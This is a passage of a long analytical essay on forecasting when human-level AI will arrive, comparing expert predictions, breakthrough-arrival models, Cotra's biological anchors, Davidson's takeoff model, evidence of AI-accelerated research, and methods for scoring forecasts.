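Hassabis's forecasts have also changed quickly. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. According to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he considered it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. He said three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala notes that news reports disagree about his earlier figures. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), DeepMind still had several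 technical limitations to overcome, even with the October forecast.

Other leading figures disagree about both the number of missing breakthroughs and what they are. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human level. LeCun says AI needs a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions, and he left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that tries to learn one from video. Hassabis agrees that world models matter but is sure that large models like today's will be a key component. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have made forecasts that leave little room for any missing breakthrough. Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and Altman has said that AI is already starting to pass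 human level.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. He expected it to take five to 20 years to develop AI that learns as well as a person.

Each of these views suits the speaker's business. Amodei and Altman sell language models, Hassabis has a large research laboratory, and LeCun and Sutskever have raised money for alternatives. The experts also have different abilities in mind. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the creativity of Einstein and Picasso, and he would add physical skill. Even if AI needs two breakthroughs to meet that definition, it might need none to do nearly all ordinary intellectual work.

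### Lists of missing abilities

A forecaster can list what AI cannot do, wait a few years, and check which abilities arrived without a new idea, instead of asking for a number. Hassabis said in 2018 that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did not understand language, and that he wanted its successors to reason with language, maths and logic. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an interview in which he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the missing abilities. In January 2026, his list also included learning continuously and learning from only a few examples.

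The last two columns of this table are rough judgements.

| Missing ability | Who pointed it out | Late 2026 | New idea required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in language, maths and logic | Hassabis, 2018 | Strong where a computer can check the answer | One at most, training on long reasoning |
| Making new discoveries | Patel, April 2025 | Achieved in mathematics | No obvious one |
| Long-term planning | Hassabis, 2026 | Good enough for substantial programming projects | No obvious one |
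| Long-term memory | Hassabis, 2026 | Partial, through longer inputs and written notes | Mostly engineering so far |
| Continual learning | Hassabis, 2026 | Unsolved | Unknown |
| Learning from few examples | Hassabis, 2026 | Much less efficient than people | Unknown |

People who expected existing ideas to achieve a lot have the better track record. But that record is a biased sample, because the problems that engineering can solve get solved first. The remaining problems may be the ones that need a new idea.

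*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. This is hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons, since an agent that cannot plan or work reliably would not succeed at longer and longer tasks. An ability can also improve for years before anyone notices the improvement in practice.

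Some lists of missing breakthroughs confuse what researchers need to understand with what a machine needs to do. In *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, Grace (2016) reports that Bach, a cognitive scientist, thought people would have to understand mental representations before they could build human-level AI. Developers have since built systems that can program and prove theorems, even though the developers understand rather little about how those systems represent anything.

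The number of capabilities that AI systems lack is a poor estimate of the number of breakthroughs needed. Hassabis named at least four gaps in January 2026 but expected one or two breakthroughs to close them. A model that kept learning from experience would also have a better long-term memory, so one idea might close both gaps.

### Base rates from past discoveries

A forecaster can ignore the missing abilities and count past discoveries. Epoch AI reviewed a model of this kind in 2022. Its developers listed discoveries since 1945 that they considered at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to the running total, and assumed that AI would arrive once the total reached some unknown number. If that number follows a Pareto distribution, which allows for very large values, a simplified version of the model is:

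chance by year t = 1 − (n₀ ÷ nₜ)^α

Here n₀ is the number of insights so far, nₜ is the number expected by year t, and α determines how much probability goes to large totals. If insights arrive at a steady rate from 1945 onward, the total will be 36% higher in 2050 than in 2022. An α of 0.27 then gives an 8% chance of AI by 2050, the same as the published model, and an α of 1 gives 27%. A forecaster can't determine the right value of α from the history of discoveries.

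The straight-line assumption is also doubtful. Many more people work on AI now than in 1945, which should speed up discovery, but the easiest ideas may already have been found. Epoch AI's staff gave this model only 3% of their combined weight, compared with 50% for Cotra's anchors.

They had more confidence in Tom Davidson's method, which treats each past year of research as a failed trial. Suppose someone in 1956 gave the first year of AI research a 1 in 300 chance of success. Under the simplest version of Davidson's rule, 70 failures lower the chance for the next year to 1 in 370. The starting value matters far more than the 70 years of evidence. Davidson's full model gave an 11% chance of success by 2050. Such methods deliberately ignore what existing systems can do, a large omission now that those systems write most of the code at some companies.

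### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo avoided counting breakthroughs by asking what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 if every computer had become a trillion (10^12) times faster in 2016, with memory increased to match. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took 10^23 FLOP to train, so a project of that kind could have used 10^35. If existing ideas and 10^35 FLOP would have been enough for transformative AI, no further breakthrough is strictly necessary.

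He described five projects.

| Project | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 computer games, text and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, let it call tools and copies of itself, and breed the teams that work best |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world |
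| Skunkworks | Search for engineering designs automatically, testing them in detailed simulations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate roughly realistic brains and adjust them until they learn |

For Neuromorph, Kokotajlo assumed that simulating one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, which he generously rounded up to about 10^25 FLOP for a year of its life. The budget would be enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution, which Cotra estimated took 10^41 FLOP. Kokotajlo thought that efficiency gain was plausible because the designers could reward intelligence directly and start with large-brained animals.

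Kokotajlo put the chance that something transformative would result at 90%, or 99% if he trusted only his own reasoning. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that raising her figure to 80% would move her median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

The argument's weakness is that most of these projects use search in place of ideas, and nobody knows how much search is enough. There is no comparable experiment to help us judge whether a hundred thousand generations of simulated brains would be sufficient.

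Kokotajlo imagined Amp(GPT-7) as a model that searches the web, clicks on links, splits tasks into parts and writes notes to itself. AI agents now do all of these things. If a 2026 training run takes 10^26 FLOP and training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, developers built these agents with the equivalent of around a millionth of the computation he allowed. The agents are not human-level AI, but his main claim remains untested because developers have covered only about half the distance from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP on a logarithmic scale.

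### How long several breakthroughs might take

Given a number of missing breakthroughs, a forecaster needs a model of when they arrive. The simplest assumes that they come at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. If researchers should make λ breakthroughs on average in the period, the chance of at least three is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

If conceptual breakthroughs follow a Poisson distribution and occur once every four years on average, the chance of at least three in a four-year period (λ = 1) is about 8%. Doubling the rate raises that chance to 32%.

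| Breakthroughs still missing | Chance within four years, at one every four years | Chance within four years, at one every two years | Median wait, at one every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 6.7 years |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 10.7 years |
| 6 | 0.06% | 1.7% | 22.7 years |

The number of missing breakthroughs matters more than the rate at which they occur. The chance is twice as high with one missing at the slower rate as with three missing at the faster rate. Forecasters who are unsure of the number should average over the possibilities. Someone who considers zero, one, two and three equally likely gets a 49% chance at the slower rate, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that none are missing.

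Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If three apparent gaps all result from one missing idea, the chance of closing them within four years is 63% instead of 8%. The 8% figure also depends on researchers finding ideas one after another. If separate teams pursue three specific ideas at the same time, and each team takes four years on average, there is a 25% chance that all three succeed within four years. One success can also attract money and people to the next problem, as happened after ChatGPT.

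A delay between discovery and use, by contrast, lowers the chances. Three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3. If developers need two years to turn an idea into a large system, only ideas from the first two years of the four can contribute. The chance of finding one missing breakthrough in time then falls from 63% to 39%, and the chance of finding three falls from 8% to 1.4%. But the missing idea could already be in a published paper that nobody has tried at scale, in which case the delay has already begun.

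### What past innovations cost to develop

How far money can raise the rate depends partly on how much computation new ideas require. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours, for less than $60 at the rental price used earlier. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

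Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed with limited compute. About half fit within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half fit on eight H100 GPUs. These shares are probably too low, since researchers with limited compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it.

Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That is about $1.4 million of H100 time, still very little for a company that spends billions on research.

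The catalogue leaves out much of the compute that new ideas require, so compute may be a stronger constraint on them than it appears. It excludes failed experiments, closed models and everything after pretraining, including the training that taught models to reason. It also excludes most of the later work to confirm that a method helps at scale, which can take a lot of compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grow with scale, a small laboratory could invent something as important as the transformer without being able to tell how good it is. Most items in the catalogue are also refinements, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a conceptual breakthrough would need.

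### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, included new ideas in a longer chain of requirements. Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable work, physical work included, for less than $25 an hour. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%

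The first two steps are conceptual: inventing algorithms for AGI and finding a way for it to learn faster than people do. The chance that both succeed is 24%. The next three are bringing the running cost below $25 an hour, building cheap and capable robots, and producing enough chips and power. The remaining factors are the chances of avoiding serious delay from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

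Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low answer, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. Even ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. The usual objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 25% chance at each. Each step is then 60% likely overall, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 30%, nearly all of it from the easy world.

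Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they used conditional probabilities, which would deal with this problem if the estimates were right. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI algorithms would build chip factories and power stations much faster than we do today. They also argued that some correlations go the other way, since a government that sees a rival close to AGI might start a war. Their reply is fair, and it makes the estimates for individual steps more important than the multiplication.

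The 16% for cost is the weakest of those estimates. It assumes that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. AI already completes some software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. Raising the cost estimate to 80% and the chip and power estimate to 90% increases the result from 0.4% to 3.9%. The result would be 6.5% for a target that needs no robots, which is closer to human-level AI as defined here.

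### Whether new paradigms shorten the wait

In his 2021 dialogue on biological anchors, Yudkowsky argued that a missing idea can be a reason to expect AGI sooner. Cotra's forecast assumed that the methods of 2020 would become steadily more efficient. Yudkowsky thought that if AGI arrived in 2040, its builders would have found a different approach instead of speeding up those methods. The new approach would use computation differently, and probably much less of it, so a forecast based on the old one would predict too late a date. He allowed that if AGI arrived as early as 2025, its builders might use a method that some researchers already knew.

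A missing idea can delay human-level AI relative to forecasts that assume existing methods will succeed at an affordable scale, and bring it forward relative to forecasts like Cotra's, in which those methods succeed only at an enormous scale.

Forecasts did move earlier after 2021, as Yudkowsky's argument implied, but no new paradigm in his sense was clearly responsible. Developers still pretrain transformers on text. Much of the change came from larger budgets and from known methods improving faster than Cotra had assumed. The best candidate for a new paradigm is reinforcement learning on long reasoning, which uses computation differently because much of it now goes to having the model attempt problems. By a generous count, that makes one new paradigm in five years, but a strict count would exclude it.

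### AI as a source of new ideas

In April 2025 Patel remarked that, as far as he knew, language models had memorised nearly every known fact without making a single discovery. They began making discoveries in 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records of discoveries to see whether the pace had increased.

Discoveries of software security flaws had clearly accelerated. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. METR thought acceleration was likely in mathematics but hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July, though a paper may not contain much of a discovery. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent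 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample.

METR considered those three results weak evidence of acceleration. It also collected cases in which AI seemed to need little expert guidance. For example, an Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis began when an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to try the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautioned that experts may still have contributed to such results by choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer.

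By contrast, METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic progress, including a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication. Training time in the language-model competition has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. In another contest, a company's AI system cut the record for training an image classifier by 23%, which is not outstanding by historical standards.

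This matters more for the forecast than the mathematics does, because a missing breakthrough in AI would be a new algorithm. Ease of checking cannot fully explain the difference, since anyone can time a training run in one of these contests. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws, that AI may be better suited to some fields, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is plausible, since Anthropic has limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with developing leading language models, and outsiders may therefore have a weaker assistant than Anthropic's own staff. But the gains companies have announced are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

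Hassabis would not accept even the mathematical results as evidence of the ability he has in mind. He told Kantrowitz that proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than settling someone else's. The distinction may matter less for AI research, where people can already state the problem. They want a model that keeps learning from experience, and an AI system would only have to find a method that works.

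If AI began to supply such methods, the arrival model would need a rising rate. If the rate started at one breakthrough every four years and doubled annually, the chance of at least three within four years would be about 91%, compared with 8% if the rate stayed constant. METR's seven public records of algorithmic progress showed no sign of a change that large up to August 2026.

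## Combining the estimates, and checking them against later data

If researchers already have the ideas they need, two numbers determine the date of human-level AI: the effective compute it requires and the rate at which effective compute grows. Ajeya Cotra combined estimates of both in 2020, and Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research in 2023. Researchers can now check the estimated growth rates against several years of data, but they still have no data on how much compute human-level AI requires.

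### From a requirement to a date, and back

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10^36 FLOP, which is 12.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is:

years = 12.5 ÷ log₁₀(g)

According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. The faster rate shortens the wait from about 22 years, until 2042, to about 12 years, until 2032. Davidson assumed 2022 methods, so a stricter calculation would put both dates up to a year later.

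A forecaster can also start from a date. For human-level AI to arrive in 2030, ten years after GPT-3, effective compute would have to grow each year by a factor of:

10^(12.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 18

Part of this could come from larger training runs. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would mean that training compute had grown 3.8-fold a year since GPT-3. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of five million, or 4.7-fold a year for ten years. That is faster than the threefold rate researchers measured from prediction error and slower than the sixfold rate they measured from benchmark scores. If methods improved threefold a year, the 2030 run would fall short by a factor of about 85.

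Any shortfall in the early years raises the growth rate needed later. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from mid-2020 to the end of 2026, it would still be 5.8 orders of magnitude short of Davidson's requirement. Reaching the requirement by mid-2030 would then take 46-fold growth a year. Someone who accepts this requirement and still expects human-level AI in 2030 must therefore expect progress to become much faster.

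### Cotra's combined model

For each year from 2025 to 2100, Cotra's spreadsheet compares the largest training run a developer could afford with the compute required. The affordable amount is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, and the requirement falls as methods improve. Each trend has a limit. These are her settings for the anchor she weighted most heavily, a brain-sized network trained on medium-length tasks.

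| Trend | Starting value | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Compute required | 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 | Halves every 2 years | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

For the other anchors, the requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, and better methods can reduce it by a total factor of 100 to 100,000.

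With these settings the two quantities meet in about 2044. Spending has then reached its limit of roughly $400 billion, and a dollar buys 8 × 10^19 FLOP:

$400 billion × 8 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP

The requirement reached its limit of 3 × 10^31 FLOP around 2040, so the run is affordable at this point in the projection. Cotra's full model gives a somewhat later date, partly because growth in spending slows gradually as spending approaches its limit.

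Cotra's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution over compute requirements that developers could afford by then. Epoch AI gives the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, says the probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early years, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low for later years, because researchers would probably find other routes. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

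### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to progress until it is transformative. Davidson instead assumed that AI would take over cognitive work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute, with 2022 methods |
|---|---|
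| 5% | 4 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 20% | 10^32 FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP |

Partial automation feeds back into progress in two ways. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors recognise its potential and spending grows faster. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, though this has little effect at first. If AI did 20% of research tasks instantly, people could spend all their time on the other 80%, and research would go at most 1.25 times as fast. At 50% the limit is twice as fast, and at 90% it is ten times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, unless the last few tasks turn out to be unusually slow.

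Alexander reports that these feedbacks moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Oddly, if a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged, the model predicts that AI will be able to do 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier. One formula sets the requirements for all tasks, so raising them for the hardest tasks lowers them for the easiest.

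In 2025 John Crox updated the model's interactive version, which had forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date to late 2034. He then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, and extended the curve upwards from there. That lowered the compute required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The two changes together moved the date to late 2028, and the average over his scenarios was 2030.

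Epoch AI's numbers, to which Alexander attributes the 2030 date, account for only about half of the shift from 2040. The rest came from the lower requirement. The 2.5% figure behind that requirement was a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to base on data. He had some test results showing that AI could do short research tasks, but none that measured its share of all research.

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, goes further on hardware. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer says it better represents how companies earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories. He is less satisfied with its treatment of software. He cannot tell how it handles the falling returns to research as algorithms approach their limits, and he thinks its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Its fastest scenarios are much slower than his own median. GATE will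 be more useful to a forecaster who expects chip factories to be the main constraint than to one who, like Kokotajlo, expects most of the acceleration to come from algorithms.

### Evidence that the feedback has begun

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments each, although they also had more computing power for those experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

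In November a second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates for work without such help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

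The harder work limits the overall gain. Suppose a researcher splits their time equally between these two kinds of task, and AI saves all the time on the tasks it completes. The researcher still has to do 21% of one kind and 75% of the other, or 48% of the original work, so research goes about 2.1 times as fast. If AI learned to handle every training run perfectly, the speedup would rise only to 2.7. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck to matter more over time, and names computing power as another.

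METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence, because it measures capabilities instead of activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors.

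If capabilities rise steadily with each order of magnitude of effective compute, doubling the speed of progress means squaring the annual growth factor of effective compute, from 10.7 to 114. The remaining 5.8 orders of magnitude would then take less than three years. The AI Futures Project's lower estimate, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, implies growth of about 56-fold a year, more than the 46-fold needed for arrival by mid-2030. A speed-up no larger than the one METR may already have measured could therefore be enough, if it lasts and Davidson's requirement is right. The lower end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up, gives only 22-fold growth a year, which would be too slow.

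Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Two months earlier, he had argued more generally against rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

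A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 4.5 months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmarks by a little under two years. That would delay the feedback without preventing it. But Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October, and continued growth would lengthen the delay. The gap may have grown because researchers give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI did find that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

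### Expected and observed growth

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. At AlphaStar's price of about $1 million for 10^23 FLOP, a training run of GPT-3's size would have cost about $3 million in 2020. Spending would have had to grow 3.2-fold a year from there to reach $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train, which implies growth of 2.7-fold a year.

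| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.6-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | Not modelled | Not modelled | Rising, but already counted in spending |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 5.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 11- to 12-fold |

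A run that lasts twice as long on the same rented chips costs twice as much, so multiplying this spending figure by a separate factor for length would count the length twice.

Spending and hardware were close to the forecast up to 2025. Together they imply a largest run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. At the H100 prices used earlier, $400 million buys about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI later projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range extending to 1.4 × 10^26, so Cotra's older forecast was more accurate. This comparison depends on the price of compute, and large companies may pay a half to a third of the usual rental rate.

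The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the usual estimate since then is about 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the second to a factor of 243, which is about 65 times larger.

She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, whose result corresponds to progress of about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement. These adjustments account for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of benchmark accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that researchers had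 already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while the most advanced models still had much more room to improve.

The observed rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time behind the threefold figure. A 22-month halving time means 1.5-fold progress a year, only slightly faster than Cotra assumed for her medium-length tasks, while a 2-month halving time means 64-fold. Cotra probably underestimated algorithmic progress, since most other measurements are also higher than her assumption, but nobody knows exactly by how much.

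Crox and Alexander both used Epoch AI's data but give different totals. Crox compares observed growth of 12-fold with an expected 2.5-fold, and Alexander compares 10.7-fold with 3.6-fold. The observed totals differ because Crox multiplied threefold algorithmic progress by about fourfold growth in training compute, while Alexander used 3.6-fold growth in compute. That compute figure is separate from Alexander's 3.6-fold figure for the total that Cotra and Davidson had expected.

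The expected totals differ more, at 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold a year. Crox's 2.5 fits the interactive version of Davidson's model, in which training compute grew about 1.9-fold a year and methods improved by roughly a quarter a year. It is also close to Cotra's rate after 2025. Averaging in the faster growth she expected before 2025 can give 3.6, so the total depends on the years chosen. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, using 12 instead of 10.7 moves the date by about seven months, while using 3.6 instead of 2.5 moves it by nine years, from 2051 to 2042.

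### Varying one input at a time

nostalgebraist, a blogger, criticised Cotra's model soon after it appeared, arguing that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. He thought this one mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips. Alexander never fully accepted this, because cheaper computing is only one of many background assumptions.

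The simplified calculation for medium-length tasks can be used to test the objection. Each row below changes one setting and keeps Cotra's values for the others.

| Change | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Requirement and its limit ten times lower | 2040 |
| Requirement and its limit ten times higher | 2051 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 4.1 years | 2054 |
| Spending grows 2.6-fold a year after 2025, up to the same limit | 2044 |
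| Methods improve threefold a year, up to the same limit | 2044 |
| Methods improve threefold a year, without a limit | 2032 |

On Cotra's original settings, nostalgebraist was right. By 2044, only the price of computing is still improving much. Spending and methods have both reached their limits, so making either grow faster doesn't change the forecast date.

The limit on algorithmic improvement mattered as much as the rate. Cotra allowed a thousandfold improvement for this anchor by 2100. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach that limit in a little over six years, by 2026. Correcting only the rate therefore leaves the date unchanged, which might suggest that algorithms are unimportant, but removing the limit as well brings the date forward by 12 years.

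The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of this kind in its 2022 forecasting tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that putting the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. Their forecast of slow spending growth was the biggest cause of the later date. By 2023, a training run had already cost more than they predicted for 2024.

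Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism in 2022. He argued that Cotra's model was too confident because it used a full probability distribution for the requirement but single values for how fast prices fell and methods improved. If algorithmic progress has no limit, the simplified calculation gives 2042 for progress of 1.4-fold a year, 2036 for twofold and 2032 for threefold. Using a single rate leaves out this ten-year spread. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions and let readers change the settings, but her main forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

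### The untested requirement

None of these corrections shows how much compute human-level AI needs. Epoch AI points out that biological anchors generally give researchers no intermediate milestones to check. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that a range of compute requirements as wide as Cotra's should reduce a reader's uncertainty about the date only slightly.

Experience can at least rule out low requirements. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it reached about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms by the end of 2026. That is above the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor but below the medians of the other five, which together have 85% of the weight.

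People can also accept the inputs without accepting the model. With the superforecasters' own estimates as inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then, defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. They evidently doubted that enough compute would produce such growth, and better data on chip prices or algorithms could not settle that question.

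Even the arrival of human-level AI might not reveal the requirement. Arrival in 2032 would fit a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 10.7-fold growth a year, or a requirement of 10^33 FLOP with about sixfold growth. Researchers would need a much better measurement of algorithmic progress to tell which was right.

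## Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities and dates

Researchers can't yet score a forecast of human-level AI in 2035, but they can grade the same forecaster's predictions about earlier events, such as next year's benchmark scores or the cost of the largest training run. If the forecaster described a whole path to human-level AI, researchers can compare its pace with the actual pace of events. Given enough predictions, they can also check calibration, meaning whether events the forecaster called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

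### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, described an early AI tournament in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions during 2019, and their average score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says p scores p × (1 − p) on average, so one who always says 82% would score about the same.

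A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Anyone can score well by giving low probabilities to a long list of startling events, since most of them won't happen. So it is best to compare forecasters on the same questions, or against a simple rule such as predicting that nothing will change.

Measuring calibration takes many predictions. Of 20 events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, 14 should happen on average, but 12 or 16 would be unsurprising. The same number of AI forecasts gives even less information about calibration, because one unexpected advance can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

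Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments work poorly for long-run questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It cites an experiment of this kind that machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

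### Forecasts from before 2013

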